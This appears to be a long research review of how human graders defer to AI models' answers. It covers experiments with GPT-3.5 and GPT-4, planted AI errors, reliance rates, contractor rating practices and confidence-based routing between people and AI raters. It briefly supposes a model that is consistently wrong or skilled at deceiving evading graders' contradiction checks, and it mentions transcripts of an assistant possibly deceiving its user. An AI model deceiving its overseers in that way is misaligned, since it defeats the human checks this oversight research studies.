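Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment on such questions. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded a first guess, chatted with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without using the web, and answered again. When the researchers had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, it got exactly three of each person's four right. A tutorial taught participants the techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as resetting the conversation to expose inconsistencies.

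Before the chat, participants got 55% of the two-option questions right, barely better than guessing. Afterwards they got 71% right, while the model alone got 75%. They would have done better with the simple strategy of copying the model whenever they didn't know the answer. Someone who knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 55%, and copying the model instead of guessing would raise that to about 77%.

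Participants made errors in both directions, which the total doesn't show. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong, and they ended up right on 72 of these. But the overall score implies that they also ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model got right. They doubted the model often enough, but their doubts were more often misplaced than useful.

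Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants had apparently corrected the model. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer, so there was nothing to correct. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, or had known the answer or got it from elsewhere. That leaves 40 in which the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. So about one time in five, people with little knowledge of the subject caught a wrong answer by questioning the model. This may be an overestimate, because someone who stops trusting the model and guesses will be right half the time. The researchers add that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

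The researchers also had half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. These participants scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's 75%, while the other half scored 69%, clearly below the model. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and in an exploratory analysis they did better where the model was wrong. But the comparison planned in advance showed no overall advantage from reading the arguments. Some other groups have had more encouraging results with longer debates.

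Time and motivation may have limited these results. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. Telling half of them about a £6 bonus for questioning techniques that an AI could imitate successfully made no measurable difference.

### Twenty minutes of research

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, better pay and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions on the same four subjects over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. Participants set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. Then they read an answer written by GPT-4 and set the slider again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they set it a third time. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that they were right "most of the time, but not all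 of the time".

Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the sentence with *klaku*, arguing that *krixa*, in the other sentence, means "scream". It first suggested looking up the exact meaning of *klaku*. That takes a minute with a dictionary, but questions about hearsay or surgical complications are harder to settle.

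The group with the research questions scored 73% and the group without them 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment was likely to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the research questions did slightly worse. That gap disappeared in a second wave of 39, who had clearer instructions and an extra $15 for each right answer. The quality of the research questions was part of the problem. Experts judged that only 39% of those GPT-4 had written for its own wrong answers would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants who had the research questions were also no more sceptical of GPT-4's wrong answers. They moved towards these as much as the others did, and moved less towards its right ones.

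Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, GPT-4 alone got 75% of the questions right, and people who had both its answers and web research got 73% or 74%. If the two sources had made independent errors, at least one of them would have been right on about 93% of the questions. The real figure is surely lower, because some questions are hard for everyone, but people seem to have gained very little from a second source.

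### Becoming surer of a wrong answer

The most worrying result is that participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after researching it. On average, this happened even when the answer was wrong. Their written explanations suggest why. One participant, who believed they had checked the answer, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. Another, who had understood only parts of a legal question, simply deferred, writing, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

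Finding nothing against an answer can be a good reason to trust it more, but only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose a grader starts out 75% confident in the model's answer, and their search finds contrary evidence for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If they find nothing, their confidence should rise to 83%. If they find something, it should fall to 27%. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 60%. If the search were useless, their confidence should stay at 75%. If a grader judges the evidence correctly, research should never raise their average confidence in wrong answers.

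The participants' confidence rose, so they gave too much weight either to what they found or to finding nothing. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out another explanation. GPT-4 got only 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and the web may happen to mislead anyone who searches those subjects without training. Comparing people who researched before seeing the model's answer with people who researched afterwards, on the same questions, would help distinguish the two explanations.

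The research helped somewhat. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, as they had in the earlier experiment with GPT-3.5. So they picked up some sign of error, but it was too weak to stop them from moving towards the wrong answer.

Both experiments used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, and Bowman's chatbot was older. Current models would probably answer many of these questions correctly, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a grader would do with a current model. A repeat would need questions hard enough for a current model to get a quarter of them wrong. Lay graders would probably know even less about those questions, and they could infer less from a search that found nothing.

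### Declining to answer

A grader with no view can also say so, which some forms allow indirectly. In Bowman's experiment, the lowest confidence setting was 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. The researchers combined answers by multiplying the probabilities that participants gave each option. Choosing 25% in effect gave all four options the same probability, so it did not change which option won. Participants in Recchia's main experiment could leave the slider at 50%, which counted as half a right answer.

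An explicit option such as "Can't confidently assess" serves the same purpose more openly, but whether graders use it depends on how it is scored. Suppose a grader earns one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and *c* points for abstaining. If *c* is zero, as it effectively was in the accuracy measure that Jain and colleagues used, abstaining never improves the grader's score. Half a point matches the average score from blind guessing on a two-option question, but copying a model that is right 75% of the time earns more. For abstaining to earn more than copying, *c* must be higher than the model's accuracy on questions the grader doesn't know. It must also be lower than the grader's accuracy on questions they do know, or they will abstain on those as well. With the weaker model in the table, *c* can be anywhere between 0.60 and 0.95, but with the stronger one it must be between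 0.90 and 0.95. It therefore gets harder to reward graders for accuracy without also rewarding them for copying as the model improves.

A developer loses little when a grader abstains instead of copying the model's answer. With the weaker model, a grader who copies when unsure produces 1,000 answers that are 70.5% accurate, while one who abstains produces 300 answers that are 95% accurate and leaves 700 blank. Those 700 answers would only have repeated the model's, which the developer already has. Someone better qualified can now look at those questions. However, the 300 answered questions are not a random sample, since the model is right on 70% of them but on only 63% of the full set.

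There is also a case against abstaining too readily, because weak hunches can be informative when combined. If eleven graders are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. That information is lost if all eleven abstain because they are unsure, or if they all copy the model. A form can preserve it by collecting each grader's own answer and confidence level before showing the model's answer.

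### Working outside one's expertise

Some developers have discouraged raters from skipping tasks. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on guidelines for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. Under the old guidelines, raters without critical expertise, for instance in coding or maths, were to "please skip this task". The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content requiring a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better able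 to do it.

Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said raters were only supposed to rate what they understood. The defence is reasonable for some tasks. A rater with no medical training can see that an answer about a drug is badly organised, or that it gives two different doses in two places, but can't tell whether a single, clearly stated dose is right. If the form has only one overall score, a high mark for clarity looks the same as a high mark for accuracy. The note helps only if somebody reads it before using the score.

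SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* describes interviews in The Guardian with AI raters who said they had to assess medical answers they weren't qualified to judge, with little training and unreasonably short deadlines. The SlashGear writer had done similar work and also found the time too short. These are a few workers' accounts, so they don't show how common the problem is.

The obvious alternative is to hire people who know the subject. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes firms such as Mercor and Surge that supply AI developers with lawyers, bankers, programmers and other professionals to write difficult questions and grade the answers. Hiring them raises *k* in the formula. But even experts need time to form a view on a particular answer, and a lawyer with five minutes to check a long contract may do little better than a layperson. A communications specialist told Bianet that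 soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over.

Graders who are stuck can also turn to another chatbot. In September 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reported on an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which had interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and seen internal documents. Two of the three said that people had lost their places for using AI to do the work, which included rating ChatGPT's answers. Mercor, which employed two of the three, confirmed that its contracts ban the practice. If a grader pastes a legal question into a second chatbot, the label depends on that chatbot's answer, even though the grader hasn't deferred to the model being graded. Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more than a person's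 and a model's did, so the label may well repeat the mistake the grader was meant to catch.

The rules in those documents are hard to enforce. They prohibit reviewers from using AI detection tools, which the documents describe as unreliable, and direct them to look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. These signs may reveal that a chatbot wrote a comment, but a grader who copies only a chatbot's verdict leaves no phrasing to examine. A ban on AI also doesn't help a grader who doesn't know the answer. Another contractor told 404 Media that they sometimes ignored the answers and chose between them at random. This complies with a ban on AI but gives the developer no information about which answer was better.

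## Answers that contradict what the grader believes

A grader who defers to a model that contradicts them may be abandoning a correct judgement or fixing a mistaken one. Researchers can tell which only if they know what the grader believed before seeing the model's answer.

### Why the first answer has to be on record

Suppose two graders each review 20 false sentences with a model's help, and their finished labels look the same, with 12 sentences marked "Accurate". Without the model, the first grader would have made the same 12 mistakes. The second would have made only two, so this grader gave up a correct view on the other ten.

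A control group that works without the model solves only part of this problem. Comparing the two groups shows how much the model's answers changed average accuracy. But if people who see those answers abandon ten right answers and correct ten wrong ones, both groups get the same score and the comparison shows no effect.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) separates two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. A grader who agrees with the model on 90 of 100 sentences from the start, and never changes an answer, has an agreement fraction of 90% and a switch fraction of zero.

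### Weight on advice

When the answer is a number, a grader can also move part of the way. Psychologists measure this movement with the weight on advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a grader gives an essay 60 out of 100, sees that an AI rater gave it 80, and settles on 65. The grader has moved 5 of the 20 points between the two scores, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the grader ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined if the two initial scores match, and negative if the grader moves away from the advice.

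Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the usual average weight people give to advice at 0.2 to 0.3. Averages pooled across many experiments are higher, at about 0.4. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) inferred the weights from people's revised estimates and found that people give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting.

A grader who discounts advice loses more accuracy when the adviser is good. If the grader and the AI rater are each typically off by 10 points, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the AI's score is 0.5. That weight brings the typical error down to 7.1 points, and a weight of 0.25 does only slightly worse, at 7.9. But if the AI rater is typically off by only 5 points, the best weight rises to 0.8 (the grader's squared error, 100, divided by the sum of both squared errors, 125), and the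 typical error falls to 4.5. A grader who keeps to 0.25 would typically be off by 7.6, which is worse than the 5 points from copying the AI rater.

Different individual behavior can also produce the same average weight. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it while the other seven ignore it. In Himmelstein and Budescu's two-stage model, people decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise have a weight between 0 and 1.

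In an experiment by Trouche and colleagues (2018), described in *Context of advice*, the researchers secretly swapped each participant's estimate with the advice. Participants then favoured the adviser's number, which they took to be their own, even though they had never had reasons for it. This counts against the explanation that people favour their own estimates because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Context of advice* also reports that people combine estimates well when none of them is their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that "blindfolded" participants, who combined other people's opinions without forming one themselves, had an advantage over participants with a full view of the problem. The blindfolded participants did not notice this advantage and felt less confident in their estimates.

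These findings seem to conflict with those in the previous section, where people with no firm view moved readily towards a model's answer, even a wrong one. A likely reason is that participants in the judge-advisor experiments first commit to an estimate, which they then defend. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes that most demonstrations of discounting come from laboratory experiments on students with little or nothing at stake. A paid grader whose employer checks the work may behave differently.

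### Two reliance rates

For labels such as "Accurate" and "Inaccurate", Schemmer and colleagues replace the weight on advice with two rates, both calculated only from cases where the person's initial answer differed from the AI's.

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person held firm.

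In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, answering each question before and after seeing an AI's verdict. People who saw only the verdict switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and kept their own answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice. If they had ignored the content of the advice and switched on a random 29% of disagreements, the two rates would have been nearly the same.

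The table compares these participants with simple strategies. The last column applies each pair of rates to the earlier example of 1,000 two-option questions, where the grader is right 70% of the time, the model is right 88% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Switches when the AI is right | Holds firm when the AI is wrong | Final accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 100% | 70.0% |
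| Always switches | 100% | 0% | 88.0% |
| Switches at random 30% of the time | 30% | 70% | 75.4% |
| Participants who saw the verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Participants who also saw highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 77.7% |
| Perfect judge of each disagreement | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |

If the two rates add up to 100%, the person is no better than chance at choosing when to switch, regardless of how often they switch. The rates add up to 101.5% for participants who saw only the verdict and 108.4% for those who also saw which words had influenced the AI, so the second group chose slightly better.

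The participants had good reason to keep their own answers, though. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. On a two-option question, such advice is no better than guessing, and the participants got 55.5% right on their own. Switching more often at random would have made them slightly less accurate, although Schemmer and colleagues call the low switching rate severe under-reliance. People might have switched more with an adviser that was right 88% of the time, so the table shows how much accuracy this behaviour would lose and is not a prediction of how people would act.

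People who reported more trust in the AI switched to correct advice more often, but they also gave up their own correct answers more often. Raising a grader's general trust therefore makes them less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept wrong advice, and lowering it does the reverse.

### Experts who scored videos twice

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied people with more expertise and a model-based AI rater. They recruited 12 people from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and teaching experience, to score 12 teaching videos on circular motion, cell division, the centres of triangles, and overfitting in machine learning. The experts scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy, visual design and whether the vocabulary suited the intended student.

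In the first round, the experts scored without seeing the AI rater's output. In the second, they saw its score and reasons for each aspect, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The instructions warned them that the AI "can be wrong" and told them to verify and not copy. They did not know that the researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with planted errors that differed from the real scores by at least two points. After removing cases that the experts couldn't have checked from the video, or where expert opinion was unclear, the researchers had 26 valid planted errors, of which nine were too generous and 17 too harsh.

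On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This improvement is hard to interpret because one researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' blind ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. If a comment pulled the reference towards the AI's score, any expert who also moved towards the AI would look more accurate, whether or not the AI was right. The AI's own average error shows how much this could matter, since it was 0.55 points against the researcher's reference but 0.85 against a consensus of the experts' blind scores. When Dong and colleagues used references built only from blind scores, the experts' improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10.

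A reference based on scores given without AI comments can also be wrong. In one video, the narrator places DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, although it happens before cell division begins. The AI rater flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it without seeing the AI's comments, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A consensus of their scores would count the AI's correct objection as an error. The improvement may be real, but its size depends on whose judgment is treated as correct. Some of it could also come from practice, because the experts were scoring the same videos a second time and no group did so without the AI.

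### What planted errors can measure

The planted errors avoid part of this problem because the researchers know where they put them. The experts' average agreement was 2.73 out of 5 for planted errors and 3.85 for sound AI scores. Dong and colleagues summarise the difference as an AUC of 0.77, which means that a randomly chosen planted error has lower agreement than a randomly chosen sound score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

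Experts can miss many errors even with an AUC of 0.77. They clearly disagreed (a rating of 1 or 2) with only 44% of the planted errors, and with 10% of the sound scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off, and real errors are often smaller than two points.

The experts may also have caught errors without checking anything, simply because the AI's score was far from the one they gave in the first round. An expert who had given a video a 4, for example, would disagree with an AI score of 1. This would explain why the experts caught larger errors more often. Scoring first is still useful because it makes later errors stand out, but the result doesn't show that the same experts would catch an error if they saw the AI's score first.

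Deference shows in how the experts changed their own scores, whereas their agreement ratings show what they thought of the AI. They changed only 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was sound. Dong and colleagues report a misdirection rate of 17%, which is the share of "revised ratings" that moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. If "revised ratings" means only the scores that experts changed, planted errors misled them in about 11 of 312 cases, and deference was almost absent. If it means every second-round score, the number is about 53. Deference would still be uncommon, but most of the changes experts made next to a planted error would have made their scores worse.

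When the AI output was sound, the experts' score changes were also concentrated in a few items. No expert changed a score on 81% of those 80 items, so nearly all the experts must have changed their scores on the remaining 15 or so. This looks more like a few points convincing almost everyone than a steady pull towards the AI, although the experts' discussion with one another may have contributed.

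Planting errors is a good way for a developer to measure deference in ordinary grading work, provided the developer takes some precautions. The developer has to mix in sound outputs, or a grader who rejects everything will look perfect. The errors also have to resemble the model's real mistakes in size and kind. Dong and colleagues reasonably screened out errors that were hard to verify, but doing so makes graders look more vigilant than they would be against real mistakes. The rate of errors may matter too, because graders who meet one every few items could stay more alert than graders who meet one in a hundred. Without a first judgement from the grader, accepting a planted error may only mean that the grader would have made the same mistake alone.

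### When objecting takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used planted errors on a much larger scale, with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. Everyone saw ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

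The researchers randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure when they called one wrong, while the other half only had to click. Half saw three wrong figures at the start, and the other half saw three right ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

People objected less when they had to enter a correction, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was therefore roughly the same, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. Measuring only accuracy would miss the harm to a developer who relies on people to catch errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether a figure is wrong and another correct it.

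Neither the bonus nor the early errors had a meaningful effect on how people handled the remaining tables. The result for early errors is surprising, since other researchers have found that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it fail. Participants may have judged each table separately, or they may not have realised that the first three figures were wrong, since nobody told them. The bonus was a weak test of whether money helps, because nine in ten people could not win it.

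Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues measured this view with a six-question survey a week before the task, so the task could not have shaped the answers. They show the size of the difference only in a plot, but it remained after they controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Their scepticism improved accuracy because four of the seven figures were wrong, but it might have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right 95% of the time. Only 1,230 of the participants had taken the survey, and the rest performed much like those with favourable views.

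Scepticism may partly reflect a habit of looking at the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI were more likely to follow its advice (a correlation of 0.43), and those who used the evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on it less. This second correlation doesn't establish whether reading the evidence makes people rely less on the AI or whether people who rely less on the AI read more of the evidence.

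Beck and colleagues did not record what people thought before they saw the AI's figure, and no group worked without one. Their experiment therefore shows when people accept errors, but not how often someone read the table correctly and then accepted the AI's figure instead.

### Rejecting a correct answer

In the same experiment, only 21% of participants accepted a correct AI figure for a table from a BlackBerry report. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would have produced about 50%, so these participants had formed a wrong view rather than guessed. To see that the figure was right, they needed to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, one based on the average mix of the local grid and the other on the supply contracts a company has signed.

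The lack of expertise that led people to reject a correct figure that looked wrong also led them to accept plausible but incorrect ones. Participants caught 82% of errors that involved a mistyped or invented number, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They could catch these errors by carefully comparing the number with a table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

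Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study also rejected correct answers. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept their own about 70% of the time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people often can't tell an AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

### Confidence, expertise and time

A grader choosing between their own answer and the model's will naturally consider how sure they are, which works if their confidence is well calibrated. In the example of 1,000 questions, the model is right in about three out of four disagreements. A grader who is right 70% of the time but feels 95% sure will keep their own answer in every disagreement and be wrong in most of them.

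According to *Knowing About Knowing*, "an illusion of human competence" can keep people from relying on a system when they should. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's blindfolded participants had the opposite problem, making better estimates but having less confidence in them. Confidence partly reflects having formed an opinion at all, so developers should check graders' stated confidence against items with known answers before giving it any weight.

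Expertise should improve both reliance rates, because someone who knows the subject can recognise both good and bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) offers some support. Its high-ability participants switched to right advice more often on complex cases than on simple ones, by about 1 to 16 percentage points, and also held firm against wrong advice more often, by 0.3 to 12 points. Perhaps they thought harder when a case looked difficult. But the experts in the video experiment all missed the mistake about DNA replication, so their expertise in teaching did not give them the knowledge of biology they needed for that item.

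Spending more time does not reliably make people more accurate. In the emissions experiment, time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. After Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics, slower people caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. They may have been more careful, or just unsure and flagging anything that looked odd. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so errors did not make them look longer.

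Developers can more easily change how much effort each response takes. When a form is pre-filled with the AI's score, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, built a grading tool that avoids this. It showed 11 teaching assistants an AI's suggested comments on economics essays but left the final comment and score boxes empty, so the assistants had to confirm every comment. The 354 students revised their essays better when their feedback came through the tool than when the assistants worked without AI suggestions, but they did not do better on a later test. The assistants said the AI's mistakes were easy to spot and correct. The trial compared the whole tool with no AI help, so it can't show what effect the empty boxes had. The assistants also saw the suggestions while forming their own views, so the trial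 can't show whether they gave up correct judgements.

Evidence from other settings suggests that many people still accept wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in only 40.0% of cases. With explanations added, the figure was 37.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy is to have graders record their own answer before seeing the model's, but they may then defend it. Schemmer and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) suggesting that people rely less on wrong advice when they have first tried the task alone. They also suspect that their own participants were anchored by their first answers, which could explain why so few switched to correct advice.

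The swapped estimates support this suspicion, since people favoured a number because they believed it was theirs. The results from the video experts also support it, since the experts often recognised a bad AI score but rarely changed any of their own scores, whether the AI was right or wrong. Neither result settles whether judging first improves discernment or only entrenches first impressions, because everyone in these experiments judged first. A direct test would randomly assign some graders to judge first and others to see the model's answer immediately, using the same items and a known mix of right and wrong answers. If judging first improves discernment, graders who do so should catch more of the model's errors without rejecting many more of its right answers. If it only entrenches first impressions, they should reject more right answers in similar proportion to the extra errors they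 catch.

The remedy may therefore not help a user who wants the best final answer. If the model is much more accurate than the user, recording a first answer could do more harm than good, because the user may then defend it. For a developer, the recorded first answer is useful even if the grader's second answer is no better. In the example of 1,000 questions with independent errors, the 348 first disagreements include 84 of the model's 120 errors, so someone who reviews only those 348 can find 70% of the errors. If the grader had seen the model's answers first and deferred every time, there would be no disagreements to review.

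Having graders answer each question before they see the model's answer helps less when their mistakes overlap more with the model's. At the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured, the graders' first answers would differ from the model's on 226 questions, but those would include only 23 of the model's 120 errors. Answering first prevents the model's answer from influencing the grader's, but it can't remove a mistake that both picked up elsewhere.

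Answering twice also adds work, and Schemmer and colleagues point out that it isn't always practical. They suggest estimating first answers from people who did the same items without AI. A developer could do something similar by giving some items to graders who never see the model's answer. This avoids anchoring the other graders to a first answer, but it shows only how the groups differ, not which graders changed their view because of the model's answer.

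When graders answer twice, the form should let them give "no view" as their first answer, so that they don't have to record a guess and then feel obliged to defend it.

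## Sending each item to a person or to a model by confidence

A developer can also decide when to defer to an AI rater, instead of leaving that decision to the grader. In hybridisation, people and an AI rater judge items separately, and a fixed rule determines whose verdict becomes the label. The rule is usually based on confidence, so the AI rater labels the items on which its confidence is high, and people label the rest. The people never see the AI rater's verdicts, so they cannot defer to them, but the developer does defer by accepting those verdicts on some items that no person has checked.

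### From fifty runs to one label

Jain and colleagues applied such a rule to their fact-checking task. Their AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that they had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict. A language model can give a different verdict each time it runs, and the method uses this variation to estimate confidence:

1. Run the AI rater 50 times on the same sentence.
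2. Discard the runs that break the required format. On average, about 33 runs remained.
3. Take the most common verdict among the remaining runs.
4. Use the share of runs that gave this verdict as the confidence. With two possible verdicts, it lies between 0.5 and 1.
5. If the confidence is above a threshold *T*, accept the verdict. Otherwise, have several people rate the sentence and take their majority vote.

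Suppose *T* is 0.62 and the AI rater produces 33 usable runs on the sentence "The canal opened in 1859." If 21 of them return "Inaccurate", the confidence is 0.64 and the label is "Inaccurate". If only 20 do, the confidence is 0.61 and people decide the label.

Machine learning researchers have studied two versions of this idea. In selective prediction, a model answers when it is likely to be right and otherwise abstains. In learning to defer, a system learns when to answer and when to defer to a person, taking into account how well people do. Jain and colleagues describe their method as a practical form of both, although it learns nothing about people beyond a single threshold. They also criticise standard learning-to-defer methods for treating people's accuracy as fixed, when practice and the choice of items can change it.

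### The gain on 1,918 sentences

In the first round, 475 people rated the full set of sentences without AI help, so the researchers could compare people with the AI rater at every level of confidence. The table splits the results at a threshold of 0.62. The second row follows from the other two by subtraction.

| AI rater's confidence | Sentences | AI rater right | People's majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
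| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,346 (82.2%) |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people got 31 more right than the AI rater did. Using their verdicts on those sentences and the AI rater's on all the others gives 1,713 correct labels, or 89.3%. More generally, let *s* be the share of items that go to people, and let *h*ₛ and *m*ₛ be the accuracy of people and the model on those items. Then

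gain over the model alone = *s* × (*h*ₛ − *m*ₛ)

Here the gain is 14.6% of 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. The formula doesn't use people's average over the whole set, so a developer can benefit from graders who are worse than the AI rater overall. The graders also rate only about one sentence in seven.

Raising *T* sends more sentences to people, which helps as long as people do better than the AI rater on those added sentences. The best threshold would have been about 0.81 if people were right 80.6% of the time on every kind of sentence and the AI rater's confidence matched its accuracy. It was much lower because the sentences that made the AI rater uncertain were also harder for people.

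Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same 1,918 sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI rater alone, so a lucky choice of threshold is less likely to explain the whole gain. The paper's appendix gives the accuracy of the people's majority vote as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but both figures are below the AI rater's.

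People in the first round also saw a mix of easy and hard sentences, whereas graders in a real system of this kind would see mostly hard ones. In a second round, the unassisted group rated only sentences on which the AI rater's confidence was 0.75 or lower. On the 280 most uncertain sentences, individual members of the group were right 67.3% of the time, still above the AI rater's 60.5%. With one grader of that accuracy per sentence, the gain would be about one point.

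### Four rules on harder tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether hybridisation works beyond fact-checking in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including science questions, reasoning puzzles, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They left one source out of the hybridisation tests because the model they used, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was already right on 98.3% of its items.

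They ran the model 20 times on each item and took its most common answer. They averaged the confidence the model stated in the runs that gave this answer, then rescaled the average to match past accuracy. They also took the majority answer of three people, who reported their own confidence. These people could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of their answers may repeat an AI's mistakes.

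Xu and colleagues tested four rules. The table applies each to three invented items, with a threshold of 60% for the model and, where the rule needs one, 70% for people.

| Rule | Use the people's answer if | Model 55%, people 50% | Model 55%, people 65% | Model 75%, people 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | the model is below 60% | people | people | model |
| Two thresholds | the model is below 60% and people are above 70% | model | model | model |
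| Threshold and comparison | the model is below 60% and no surer than people | model | people | model |
| Comparison only | the model is no surer than people | model | people | people |

The rules also differ in how much human work they require. With one threshold, the developer knows before asking anyone which items need a person's answer. The next two rules require people's answers and confidence on every item below the model's threshold, even if the developer then uses the model's answer. The rule that uses only comparison requires them on every item.

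Xu and colleagues set the thresholds on 634 items and measured accuracy on 952 others, which avoids the main weakness of the DeepMind result. GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. The best rules scored 69.3%, or four more correct answers than the model alone. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment was far too small to detect such a difference reliably. They reported results for the comparison-only rule just on a smaller set of items, those on which the model was least confident.

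Routing by confidence gained four correct answers over using the model alone, out of a possible 85. People and the model were both right on 390 of the 952 items, only the model was right on 266, only people were right on 85, and neither was right on 211. A perfect rule would have used the people's answers on those 85 items (8.9% of the total) and scored 77.8%. The actual routing sent only nine of them to people. Since the net gain was four, it must also have replaced about five correct model answers with wrong human ones.

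### Why low confidence found the wrong items

The model's average confidence was 0.81 when both people and the model were right, 0.77 when only the model was right, 0.65 when only people were right, and 0.52 when neither was. A low threshold therefore mostly selects questions that neither got right. A higher one includes more of the items that people could correct, but also many that only the model got right. Even when Xu and colleagues used the test answers to choose the best single threshold, accuracy rose only to 69.5%.

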